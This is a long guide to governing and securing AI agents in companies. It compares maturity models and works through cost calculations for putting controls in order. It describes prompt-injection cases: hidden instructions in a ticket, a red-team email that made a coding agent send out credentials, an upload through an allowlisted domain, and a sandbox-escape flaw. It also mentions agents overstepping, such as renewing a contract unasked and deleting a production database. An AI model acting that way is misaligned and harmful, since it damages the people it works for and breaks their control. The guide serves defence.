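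The Alliance advises most programmes to start with the foundational domain, because without working governance and identity the rest is "mostly aspirational". After that, an organisation should rank its gaps by risk and dependencies. Some level 4 capabilities in one category assume level 3 in another, and the companion document lists these dependencies as guidance rather than strict requirements. The reasoning is sensible, but it rests on expert judgement, and some parts have been reviewed more thoroughly than others. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, reports that the overall structure received more than 600 public comments, but the indicators had not been through public review when the Alliance released them in May.

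The Alliance advises against aiming for level 5 in every category or, for most organisations, even in most categories. The step from level 4 to level 5 is often steep, and for many uses the extra reduction in risk doesn't justify the cost. For many enterprises, the Alliance suggests levels 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural categories, with higher levels only where their use of AI calls for them. Small organisations and those just starting with AI might aim for levels 2 to 3.

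### Agent identity, stage by stage

The AISMM's identity category covers staff access to AI services, the accounts and permissions of agents and tools, how agents delegate permissions, and how credentials are created and retired. A separate model on the Alliance's website focuses on agents. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) describes five stages, and the invented company's production key can illustrate them.

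At stage 1, nobody in the security team knows that the coding agent has the key. At stage 2, the key is in an inventory, but no one has assessed what it can reach. At stage 3, the record names the head of engineering as owner, gives the agent's purpose as fixing bugs and running tests, and lists its actual permissions, which show that an agent meant for fixing bugs can delete customers' records. At stage 4, the company replaces the key with a credential that covers only the current task, expires soon and can be revoked immediately. At stage 5, software does all this for every new agent, including any that another team creates without telling the security team.

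Borah rates the blast radius as critical at stage 1, then high, medium, low and finally minimal. The drop from critical to high is doubtful, because Borah also writes that exposure doesn't change between stages 1 and 2: permissions are just as broad, and nobody is watching for misuse. Strictly speaking, the blast radius also stays the same at stage 3, since the excess permissions are now visible but still in place. The main protection comes at stage 4. The earlier stages make it possible to find and fix excessive permissions across hundreds of agents, but a company that already knows about one dangerous key should cancel it immediately.

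According to Borah, most programmes stop at stage 2, because discovery produces a number that grows each quarter, while the next stage involves persuading other teams to put their names to credentials. Companies also often claim stage 4 after moving their keys into a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials securely. A thief will find such a key harder to steal, but an attacker who takes over the agent can do just as much with it. (Borah works at Akto, which sells security products for agents. That is a reason to be careful about the choice of identity as the place to begin, though the point about secrets managers is true whoever makes it.)

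Borah also lists six requirements for any agent in production: its own identity, an owner from the day it is created, permissions justified by its purpose, a credential that expires before the company would normally detect a theft, a complete audit trail, and a tested way to revoke access within seconds. An organisation first meets all six at stage 4. These stages don't exactly match the Alliance's levels, but they suggest that a small company can reasonably aim for level 2 or 3 for its overall programme and still need much stronger controls on one particular agent.

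### The SANS model and its caps

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published its model in the same month. *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) divides a security programme into three pillars: Protect (securing AI systems), Utilize (using AI in security work) and Govern (policy and oversight). An organisation gets a score from 0 to 5 for each pillar and an overall stage from 1 to 5. A capability without documentary evidence can score no more than 2.

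An organisation must classify its data before it can leave stage 1, because it can't write a useful AI policy without knowing where its sensitive data is. From stage 3, every agent needs a managed identity and a documented human owner. Under the principle of least agency, Cochran also asks organisations to confirm that a task needs an autonomous agent before they decide on the agent's permissions. The recommended target ranges from stage 2 for a company that uses little AI to stage 5 for one that markets itself on AI security.

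The overall stage starts as a weighted average, normally 35% Protect, 35% Govern and 30% Utilize. Two rules then limit it to at most one stage above the Govern score and at most one stage above the lowest pillar score. A company that scores 5 on Protect, 5 on Utilize and 1 on Govern has an average of 3.6, but the rules reduce it to 2. Rounding aside, the governance rule is redundant, because the lowest pillar score can never be higher than the Govern score.

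The caps prevent a company from hiding weak governance behind good technology, but they can also penalise a company whose agents are well protected. Suppose a company scores 4 on Protect, 4 on Govern and 1 on Utilize because its security analysts investigate alerts by hand. Its average is 3.1, but its overall stage is also 2. Fogel's point about machine speed is some reason to count automated monitoring. However, SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), a 15-question self-assessment, also covers in its Utilize pillar whether analysts use AI to hunt for threats and whether they can see through vendors' claims about AI. These skills are useful but have little to do with whether the refund agent is safe. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves the security team's own use of AI out of its model.

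The self-assessment also shows why levels from different models aren't interchangeable. Its score of 3 for agent identity means that every agent has its own identity, limited access and a documented owner, whereas Borah's model introduces limited access at stage 4. Customers therefore can't tell much from a supplier's report of "level 3 for agent identity" unless the supplier also names the model.

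SANS Institute says that a 30-person company with evidence for stage 2 has stronger security than an enterprise that claims stage 3 without documents. That may often be true, but a company can restrict its agents well and write little down. Without documents, an assessor can't confirm that it has done so. Cochran reports field assessments with practitioners and a review by an expert panel, while Naik and colleagues note that the scoring has no peer-reviewed validation.

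### AI-ZTMM and the agent's actions

*An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) extends CISA's zero trust model to what agents do after they have gained access. The extended model, AI-ZTMM, keeps CISA's five pillars and four stages and adds 41 security functions, such as checking that an action fits the agent's task. An organisation gets a separate level for each pillar, with no combined score, and sets its own priorities.

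The most useful part for deciding how much oversight an agent needs is a method for sorting its actions into *permitted*, *conditional* and *prohibited*. The organisation rates each action as High, Moderate or Low on seven factors: how hard it is to reverse, how immediate its effects are, how sensitive the data is, whether it communicates externally, how much privilege it uses, how autonomously the agent acts, and how much it affects. An action is high-risk when

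*n*<sub>H</sub> ≥ 2 or *Esc* is true,

where *n*<sub>H</sub> is the number of factors rated High, and *Esc* means that an action with a single High factor meets a critical condition the organisation defined in advance. A high-risk action becomes conditional if controls such as human approval can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and prohibited if they can't. Anything forbidden by law, safety rules or company policy is prohibited whatever its ratings.

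Mok and colleagues apply this to an agent that can close a coolant valve in a factory. Four factors are High because the action takes effect at once, may cause irreversible damage, affects a large part of the process and needs no approval. They class the action as conditional because no rule forbids it outright, and prior approval and checks on the command can make the risk acceptable.

The method is rather blunt for small actions. A $20 refund from the customer-service agent could have two High factors, since the money leaves immediately and nobody approves it. That would make the refund high-risk even though the company would barely notice the loss. A person may not have to approve every refund, because the conditions may also be automatic, and a software-enforced refund limit could be enough. Mok and colleagues say the threshold of two is a working rule they refined with a panel of experts,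 not a figure from the literature.

The AI-ZTMM paper also checks the model against 38 published attack cases. CISA's original model has no directly relevant control for 59.7% of the attack stages, while the two models together directly cover 84.4%. AI-ZTMM therefore covers many subjects that CISA's model leaves out, but this check doesn't show that the controls would have stopped those attacks.

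### What a programme level can tell you about one agent

| Model | What it rates | What it orders | What it leaves to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | How well governance matches a type of agent | Levels of governance, set against adoption tiers | Which controls to add, and how far to cut permissions |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The AI security programme | Indicators at levels 2 to 5 in each of twelve categories | The target for each category and the order of work between them |
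| SANS (Cochran) | The programme, including its own use of AI | Five stages with prerequisites and caps | How to protect a particular agent |
| AI-ZTMM (Mok and colleagues) | Control over agents' actions | Four levels in each of five pillars | Which pillar to improve first, and what terms such as "real time" mean locally |

None of these results measures how safe a single agent is. The Cloud Security Alliance says this about its own model, and refers readers who want to know whether one project is secure to its controls catalogue and questionnaire. A programme's maturity level summarises many agents, but an attacker needs to compromise only one. If a company has 200 agents and manages the identities of 94% of them, twelve remain unmanaged. An agent picked at random is probably managed, but the coding agent could still be one of the twelve.

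In Borah's example of how this happens, a customer-support agent reads a ticket that contains a hidden instruction to look up a different customer and include their details in its reply. The agent's token can read the entire customer table because it was created from an existing role for a two-week pilot and nobody narrowed it afterwards. The agent logs in correctly and makes only permitted requests. A company with good policies, trained staff and a modern monitoring system could still have this token, because the mistake was one decision about one agent.

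Averaging scores hides the problem further. Many companies have managed their employees' accounts for decades but their agents' accounts for only a few months. A score of 5 for people and 1 for agents averages to a respectable-sounding 3, so Borah recommends reporting the two separately.

The agents that read public price lists, by contrast, could run at a company with almost no AI governance and still do little harm, because they have so little access. A programme level is better evidence about agents a company hasn't built yet, since good approval and identity processes make them less likely to start with excessive permissions. To judge an agent already in use, someone has to look at its permissions.

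### Whether the levels measure the right thing

Maturity levels may measure the wrong thing even when used to rate a programme. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that existing maturity models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether they suit the way agents fail. This criticism includes the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has been studied in simulations. The paper distinguishes failures at four scales: a single agent may drift from its task, a group of agents may spread an error, people who supervise agents may face more decisions than they can judge, and a large automated fleet may slowly get worse without anyone noticing. A filter that keeps one agent on task does not show how 200 agents will affect each other.

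Telukunta and colleagues derive a condition for human supervision from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it must deal with. The condition is that the variety people can handle, multiplied by the help they get from software, must at least equal the variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak.

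Suppose the manager in the procurement workflow can carefully review 20 orders an hour, and the agents send 200 on a busy morning. (Counting orders is a simplification, because Ashby's principle concerns the number of different situations, not just the volume.) If software settles the routine orders and forwards one in ten, the manager can keep up. Without that software, the manager will probably start approving orders unread. An assessor could record that the company meets OWASP's level 2 requirement for human approval in both cases, because a person approves orders, but the approval is effective only in the first.

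A defender of maturity models can answer that an activity has to exist before anyone can judge whether it fits. For example, a company with no monitoring can't adapt it to groups of agents. The objection also applies to some models less than others. OWASP compares governance with the type of agent, Mok and colleagues look at individual actions, and the Cloud Security Alliance gives reasons for its indicators and lets organisations replace them. Telukunta and colleagues also criticise existing models for averaging scores, which lets a strong area make up for a weak one, but the SANS caps prevent much of that.

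Their evidence for the alternative is limited. They report that 82% of the documented failures they studied involved more than one scale, but they defined the scales and classified the failures themselves. All 35 of the public deployments they scored fell into the lowest maturity band. That could mean practice is poor everywhere, but companies also rarely publish details of their internal controls. A maturity rating that puts every deployment in the same band can't yet help anyone choose between them.

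OWASP's table still has the important weakness raised in the objection. It shows how much governance an agent needs, but its levels require the same kinds of measures whether the risk comes from one agent with a shell or from three agents passing messages. A company can partly make up for this by testing whether each activity has its intended effect. Borah, for instance, suggests measuring how long a stolen credential keeps working, which can be weeks even when the inventory is complete. In the procurement workflow, the company could add a few obviously wrong orders on a busy morning and count how many the manager approves.

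## Criteria for deciding which controls come first

A governance level gives a rough idea of how much oversight an agent needs, but the company still has to choose which control to work on next. It could finish the inventory, cancel the coding agent's production key, buy a filter for prompt injection, or have a person approve every refund. Published frameworks rank such controls by six main criteria. These often produce different rankings, and a team that relies on any one of them alone can put the wrong control first.

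### Dependency

Some controls can't work until others are in place. A company can't monitor an agent that nobody has listed, and software can't enforce a refund limit until someone has decided what the limit is. For this reason, the Cloud Security Alliance puts governance and identity first, and SANS keeps an organisation at stage 1 until the organisation has classified its data.

A real dependency between two controls is a strong reason to put one first, but people apply the idea too broadly. For example, a company needs a complete inventory before it can claim to monitor all its agents, but it only needs to know about its coding agent to monitor that one. One way to test a claimed dependency is to pick a single agent and ask what would fail if the earlier control were missing.

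A dependency between two controls also doesn't show whether either is worth the money. A company needs an inventory before it can automate a review of every agent's permissions, but if that review would find little, the company shouldn't start with either.

### Blast radius and reversibility

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt they would then lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to a single agent:

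expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius, which here means how much the agent can reach, takes the place of the amount owed. Suppose that the coding agent has a 2% chance each year of damaging the production database, that such an accident destroys half of what the agent can reach, and that the database is worth $10 million. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $100,000 a year. A customer-service agent with a 50% chance of a harmful episode each year, the same severity and $400,000 within reach has the same expected harm. Although the formula rates the two agents equally, the company could probably absorb a $200,000 loss from refunds, while losing $5 million might close it. That is a good reason to deal with the coding agent first.

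Reversibility matters for a similar reason. If the coding agent deletes records, the company can restore them from a backup, but a backup doesn't help if an attacker copies them. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, neither detection nor attempts to reverse the damage can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action. This is realistic for a command that takes effect at once, but not for a payment that software holds for an hour while someone checks it. So adding a delay can make detection useful. The paper's figures are only illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibration against real deployments the central open problem.

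Singapore's government gives limits of this kind an early place in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which it launched at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority developed it. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance on technical and non-technical measures, building on a more general AI framework from 2020. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four dimensions:

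- assessing and bounding the risks upfront
- making humans meaningfully accountable
- implementing technical controls and processes
- enabling end-user responsibility

Bounding a risk means limiting how much can go wrong, and "upfront" implies doing so before the agent starts work. The other three headings don't imply an order, so a company that follows the list still has to decide, for instance, whether to train its users before or after it improves its logs.

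In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) describe Singapore's framework as the only formal one that explicitly addresses agentic AI, and note that neither the European Union nor the United States has an equivalent. This claim fits governments better than industry, since OWASP had published its list of agent risks a month earlier. They quote the framework's definition of agentic AI as systems that use agents to plan across multiple steps towards specified objectives, though the framework acknowledges that there is no agreement on exactly what an agent is.

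Ranking by blast radius ignores how likely the damage is. An agent that can change every price in a shop but reads only the company's own spreadsheet would rank above a refund agent that strangers try to trick every day. The company may also be unable to reduce an agent's reach without making it useless.

### Likelihood of attack

Incident records seem a natural way to find out which failures are likely. OWASP first used them in the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, its separate list for software that uses large language models. Earlier editions relied on votes by hundreds of practitioners. In its announcement, OWASP (2026) writes that it tested this expertise against thousands of real incidents, but it does not give the weight of each. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports weights of 75% for the vote and 25% for the incident data.

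The security vendor ReversingLabs spoke to Steve Wilson, the list's founder, about the data. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers that identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The project leaders gave the vote more weight than the records because they didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh practitioners' votes. The records counted for a quarter, which was enough to move a risk by a tier where the two differed widely.

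This choice strongly affects where prompt injection ranks. It is first on the list but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or software act on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the widest gap in the list. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

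In an invented example scored out of 10, prompt injection gets 10 from voters and 1 from the incident record, while misinformation gets 2 and 9. If votes count for 75% and incidents for 25%, prompt injection scores 7.75 and misinformation 3.75. With equal weights, both score 5.5. The difference comes entirely from the judgement about how far to trust the incident data, which is the same in both cases.

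OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, or if victims noticed a leak but never found the instruction that caused it. A company considering its first defence needs to know how often attacks succeed against similar companies without one, which a public total of incidents doesn't show.

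The vote and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. This gives some support to limiting permissions early. But the list ranks risks, so a team still has to find out how much each control would reduce them. Counting incidents also gives a small mistake the same weight as a ruinous one. The project leaders told readers to use the separate agent list once a model has tools, memory and downstream consequences, so the new ranking applies only indirectly to the agents in the inventory.

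### Enforced and model-based controls

The 2026 list opens with advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". It recommends a surrounding system in which nothing important breaks when an attacker does fool the model. This favours enforced controls, because a successful injection can't override their rules.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends putting such a control in the system that receives the agent's requests. That system should check every request against policy and decide whether to allow it. In the invented company, the payment system should enforce the $200 refund limit. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, a customer can try to persuade the model that an exception applies.

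Dave Hayes, a vice president at the identity company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. His argument is that software can apply permissions predictably even though a model's behaviour varies. (FusionAuth sells software for managing access, so Hayes has a commercial interest in this order.)

Enforced controls are limited by the rules people can write. A fraudster who falsely claims that a lamp is broken and asks for $150 stays within the refund limit. A model-based check might detect that forty customers have made the same claim about the same lamp. Misinformation is even harder to catch with a fixed rule, because a wrong stock figure can look like a correct one. Enforced controls should usually come first where a single action could do great damage, but they can't replace judgement in work that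 depends on it.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagrees more fundamentally. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces new behaviour each time. He expects companies to respond to OWASP's advice by adding gates and approval steps, but he would rather they detect failures quickly, find the cause and let the system adapt. He also thinks that restricting an agent makes it worse at repairing its own security gaps.

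This criticism is reasonable for a company that tries to approve every step. It applies less to permission limits, which don't require anyone to predict behaviour. The company can cancel the production key without knowing what the coding agent would have done with it. Fast feedback helps little if the first failure sends the customer database to a stranger, though it may well be the better investment for mistakes that are frequent, small and easy to undo.

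### Cost and delay to users

The choice of which controls come first should take into account how much each one slows down work. Suppose the company has a person approve all 100 refunds the customer-service agent makes each day. If each approval takes two minutes and staff time costs $30 an hour, that is $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. Customers also wait longer, especially at night. It may be cheaper to require a person's approval only for repeat claims and accept some fraud on the rest.

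Users who find a control too slow may go around it. A developer who has to approve 60 commands an hour might install an unapproved coding agent that doesn't ask for approval, and the company then has a new agent at AT0 with no controls. The budget for the original control won't reflect this risk.

Frameworks usually consider cost only in general terms, as SAMM does with its easier lower levels and the Cloud Security Alliance with its advice on level 5. Ranking controls by cost can favor ones that do very little, such as a new policy document, which costs almost nothing but doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database.

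Some controls, such as usage limits, offer a lot of protection with little disruption to users. Eilon Cohen, who heads research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including calls to the model, code execution and repeated attempts at a failed step. An agent caught in a loop can use up a month's budget without an attacker being involved. Cohen recommends spending limits for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, and circuit breakers that stop abnormal use. An ordinary user may never reach a limit of, say, 50 tool calls, so the limit causes almost no delay.

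### Legal duty

A law can require a control by a certain date even if the control ranks low on the other criteria. Singapore's framework sets no such requirement. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that use another company's agents.

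Laws that don't mention agents can also impose duties. Raji and Bashir note that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation cover AI tools that handle personal data, and that violations can bring administrative, civil or criminal penalties. The coding agent's access to customer records is therefore a legal matter.

Legal duty is an imperfect criterion because lawmakers may have been addressing a different problem. Constantin reported that Europe's newest reporting deadline took effect on 11 September 2026 but was not aimed at what agents may do. It comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their digital products. An agent that deletes a database using a permission it was given may involve no such vulnerability, so a company could fully meet the reporting duty without restricting its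 most dangerous permission.

A team should treat a legal requirement as a condition every plan must meet, rather than give it a score that a cheap alternative could beat. It can then compare the plans that meet every deadline.

### Adding up the loss from an order

The criteria are easier to combine if the team estimates what each plan would cost in total. Divide the planning horizon into periods, such as months. Let *S*<sub>t</sub> be the set of controls in place in period *t*, and let *L*(*S*) be the *residual risk*, the expected loss per period that remains with a set *S* in place. The loss from an order is

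Σ<sub>t</sub> *L*(*S*<sub>t</sub>) + the cost of the controls.

The aim is to minimize this total. Blast radius and likelihood affect *L*, cost to users counts as part of the cost of the controls, and dependencies determine which orders are possible. Because *L* is an average, a plan with a low total can still carry a small chance of ruin, as with the $5 million database. Before comparing totals, the team should reject any plan that leaves the company exposed to a loss it couldn't survive.

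*L* depends on the whole set because controls overlap, as the classifier and the block on outgoing mail did in the earlier example. In another invented case, a company expects to lose 200,000 euros over one year if it does nothing. Filter A, a classifier for prompt injection, costs 25,000 euros and removes 60% of the loss. Permission and network limits (B) cost 40,000 euros and remove 80% of whatever loss remains. Both work for the whole year.

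Used alone, A saves 120,000 euros, or 4.8 euros per euro spent, and B saves 160,000, or 4.0 per euro. A team that ranks by this ratio buys A first. It then adds B, which is still worth buying because it removes 64,000 of the remaining 80,000 euros.

| Controls in place | Expected loss (€) | Cost of controls (€) | Total (€) | Total if A removes only 10% (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
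| A | 80,000 | 25,000 | 105,000 | 205,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| A then B | 16,000 | 65,000 | 81,000 | 101,000 |

Counting expected losses, B alone would have been 1,000 euros cheaper than both controls together. Once B is in place, only 40,000 euros of expected loss remain, and A costs 25,000 euros to remove 24,000 of that. A's ratio of 4.8 was correct only for a company with no other controls.

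The last column shows what happens if attackers study the filter and find wording that gets past it, cutting its effect to 10%. A alone then saves 20,000 euros and no longer pays for itself. B's total doesn't change, assuming that rewording an attack doesn't get around a network rule.

Now suppose B needs an inventory first, because the company can't limit agents it hasn't found. The inventory costs 10,000 euros and prevents no loss by itself. Scored separately, it saves 0 euros per euro spent and ranks below A and B. A company with 65,000 euros that followed the scores would spend everything on A and B. B wouldn't work without the inventory, so the total would be 80,000 euros of remaining loss plus 65,000 of spending, or 145,000. Buying the inventory and B instead would have cost 50,000 and brought the total to 90,000.

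The team could score the inventory and B as a package, which saves 3.2 euros per euro spent. This keeps the prerequisite with the control that needs it, but A still looks better at 4.8. With all three controls, the total is 91,000 euros, slightly more than for the package without A. The team has to compare totals for whole sets of controls to see this.

### Controls that take time to introduce

The one-year case assumes that every control works from the first day. In practice, a company can often switch on a filter within days, while an inventory and new permissions might take six months. Suppose these timings hold, the company plans for two years, and each control has a one-off cost. Without controls, the expected loss is 100,000 euros per half-year.

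| Plan | Loss in first half-year (€) | Loss in each later half-year (€) | Total with controls (€) | Total if A removes only 10% (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40,000 | 40,000 | 185,000 | 385,000 |
| Inventory and B only | 100,000 | 20,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| A at once, inventory and B after six months | 40,000 | 8,000 | 139,000 | 219,000 |
| Inventory and B after six months, then A | 100,000 | 8,000 | 199,000 | 229,000 |

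The last two plans use the same controls at the same prices, but their totals differ by 60,000 euros if the filter works as hoped, all from the first six months. The filter is now a good stopgap, though it wasn't quite worth buying when B worked immediately.

As a stopgap, the company could also cancel the production key or pause its riskiest agent on the first day, without waiting for the full inventory. Applying least privilege to all agents might take six months, even though the first and most valuable part takes ten minutes, so a team should divide large controls into parts before ranking them.

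### Testing whether the order survives

Some of the numbers in such a calculation are fairly solid. A supplier can quote a price, and an administrator can look up the refund limit or count the records an agent can read. People usually have to guess the expected annual loss, a filter's effect against attackers who adapt, the overlap between two controls, and the time users will lose. Research on governing agents has few figures for any of these. Raji and Bashir narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed papers and labelled only one of them empirical. Most of the others were conceptual or legal.

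The simplest test is to change one guess until the best plan changes. In the one-year case with the inventory included, adding A to a plan that already has the inventory and B pays for itself once the expected loss exceeds about 208,000 euros. The estimate was 200,000 euros, about 4% lower, and nobody can estimate such a loss that precisely, so the calculation can't settle whether to buy A. The result for B is much clearer, because B belongs in the cheapest plan whenever the expected loss is above 125,000 euros.

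The example assumed that B removes 80% of the loss whether or not A is in place, but the actual reduction depends on how much the attacks they stop overlap. If A stops only attacks that B would also stop, the two together leave 40,000 euros of loss, and the total without the inventory is 105,000. If A stops everything B misses, no loss remains and the total is 65,000. Testing A and B separately would give the same results in both cases. To learn which case is closer to the truth, the team has to run the same attacks against both controls together and see which ones get through.

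The company can also vary several guesses at once by choosing a plausible range for each, drawing values at random many times, and counting how often each plan is cheapest. If only one input is uncertain, a short calculation is enough. In the two-year case, starting with A is worthwhile if the filter removes at least 16% of the loss. If the company considers every value between 10% and 60% equally likely, the probability of that is about 89%. The result depends on the range, and a team that relied on its supplier's brochure might have set the lower limit above 10%.

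When the best order changes within the plausible range of an estimate, a more accurate estimate may be worth getting. The company could spend a week testing the filter against newly worded attacks before it signs a contract. If it can't wait, it could rent the filter by the month while it builds the permission limits, then cancel the subscription if the filter catches too little.

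## Putting controls in order for a single agent

A team will rarely have good enough estimates to calculate the best order of controls for every agent, so it needs a default order that it can change for a particular agent when there is a reason to.

Three companies that build agents have published relevant advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) ends with a checklist of first actions for heads of security. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how its engineers limited three products and where those limits failed. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts which capabilities one agent may combine. All three companies benefit when customers trust agents, but Anthropic's account is especially useful because much of it is about the company's own mistakes.

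The order below suits an agent that a company runs itself, such as the invented company's customer-service agent.

| Control | Why it comes here | Whether the frameworks agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A named owner and the agent's own identity | Nobody can limit, trace or stop an agent separately while it uses a person's account | Yes, on the control and its early place |
| 2. Least privilege and short-lived credentials | They reduce the damage from attacks and mistakes alike | Yes on the control, mostly on its place |
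| 3. Separation of private data, untrusted content and outside communication | It breaks the path that a prompt injection needs to leak data | Widely recommended, but the place is an inference |
| 4. A sandbox with network limits | It contains what the agent does with its remaining permissions | Widely recommended, but the place is an inference |
| 5. Human approval for irreversible actions | People review better when they get fewer requests | Yes on the control, but OWASP's levels put it earlier |
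| 6. Full logs and a tested way to stop the agent | They shorten a failure but can't undo a leak | Yes on the control, but the place is an inference |
| 7. Injection classifiers and anomaly detection | They catch part of what remains and miss some new attacks | Yes that they can't be the only protection, but the last place is an inference |

The numbers show what to work on first when the team can't do everything, but the team can start one control before finishing another. For example, an agent with its own account already has a simple kill switch. If a product comes with a classifier, the company should enable it on the first day as a stopgap.

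OWASP's governance levels introduce human approval at level 2 and enforcement by software at level 3. The order here reverses those two steps because, for a single agent, the evidence on how people handle approvals favours putting software enforcement first.

### An identity and narrow permissions

OpenAI's checklist begins with an inventory that records each agent's owner and purpose, what it can reach and what it can do. The customer-service agent already has its own service account, so adding it to the inventory takes little work. The coding agent still needs its own account. It uses a developer's, so the company can't cut the agent's permissions without also cutting the developer's.

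Once the agent has its own identity, the company can give it permissions for one task at a time. In OpenAI's description, software creates a token for each task and ties it to the agent and to the person who requested the task. The agent's software then exchanges that token for a narrower credential, which works for one system and one kind of action and soon expires. While the customer-service agent handles a complaint, its credential could cover only that customer's orders.

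If a thief copies a credential at a random moment before it expires, a 30-day credential will work for another 15 days on average, and a 15-minute one for another seven and a half minutes. Expiry helps much less against an attacker who controls the agent itself, because the agent can keep requesting new credentials. In that case, only narrower permissions limit the damage.

Even narrow permissions can allow an action nobody wanted. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may be within the rules, but renewal commits the company to a contract nobody asked the agent to sign. A payment limit wouldn't catch this. The company would need to treat new commitments as a separate kind of action and send them to a person.

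### The Rule of Two

The permissions an agent really needs can still be dangerous in combination. Meta's rule is that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes input that an attacker could have written.
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

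If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent's actions need approval from a person or some other reliable check. Starting a new session helps because it clears the text the model reads, including any hidden instructions.

Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that could leak an inbox after reading a malicious message. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it where there is no private data, such as in a test environment. The developer can also restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. Each version blocks the leak, but only the one that restricts C would be much use to somebody with a normal inbox.

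The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C is broader than his third property. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can access and delete private files, but can't contact anyone, avoids the trifecta and still breaks Meta's rule.

The customer-service agent has all three properties: it reads messages from strangers (A), looks up orders and contact details (B), and issues refunds (C). The company can't remove A, because the agent's job is to talk to strangers. It can weaken B by limiting each session to the orders of the logged-in customer, so that an injection from that customer reveals only the customer's own data. It can weaken C by having the payment system send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Whether these limits count as a "reliable means of validation" under Meta's rule is debatable, but they leave an attacker little to gain.

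An agent may also change its combination during a session. It could search the web with A and C, then lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. It can't regain that communication later in the session, because an instruction from a web page may still be in the text the model reads when it reaches the private data.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The Replit incident is a good example, because an agent with only B and C would satisfy the rule and could still delete a production database. Least privilege therefore comes before separation, and a company shouldn't treat an agent as safe just because it has only two of the three properties.

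### The sandbox and its network rules

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. It works the same way whether an agent misbehaves because of a careless user, a faulty plan or an attacker. For instance, if a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can copy it.

Some attacks give a classifier very little to detect, as an internal security exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-based controls look for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Limits on files and network access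 would have stopped the transfer regardless of who asked for it. The exercise tested one prompt at one company, so 24 out of 25 isn't a general success rate.

Network limits can fail too. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The software allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic's engineers now regard an approved address as permission to use everything available there. They fixed the problem with software that accepts only the credential issued for the user's session.

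The customer-service agent could have a similar weakness. It has to contact the courier's booking service, and if anyone can open an account there, an attacker might get the agent to put other customers' addresses in the notes of a booking. The team should therefore list both the approved network addresses and what the agent can do at each one.

The agent also mustn't be able to change the sandbox's settings. Help Net Security describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, another coding agent, that let the agent's own output redefine the boundary of its sandbox. A company should build as little of the sandbox as it can. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up, but a filter its own engineers had written failed in its most consequential incident.

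### Approvals, logs and a way to stop

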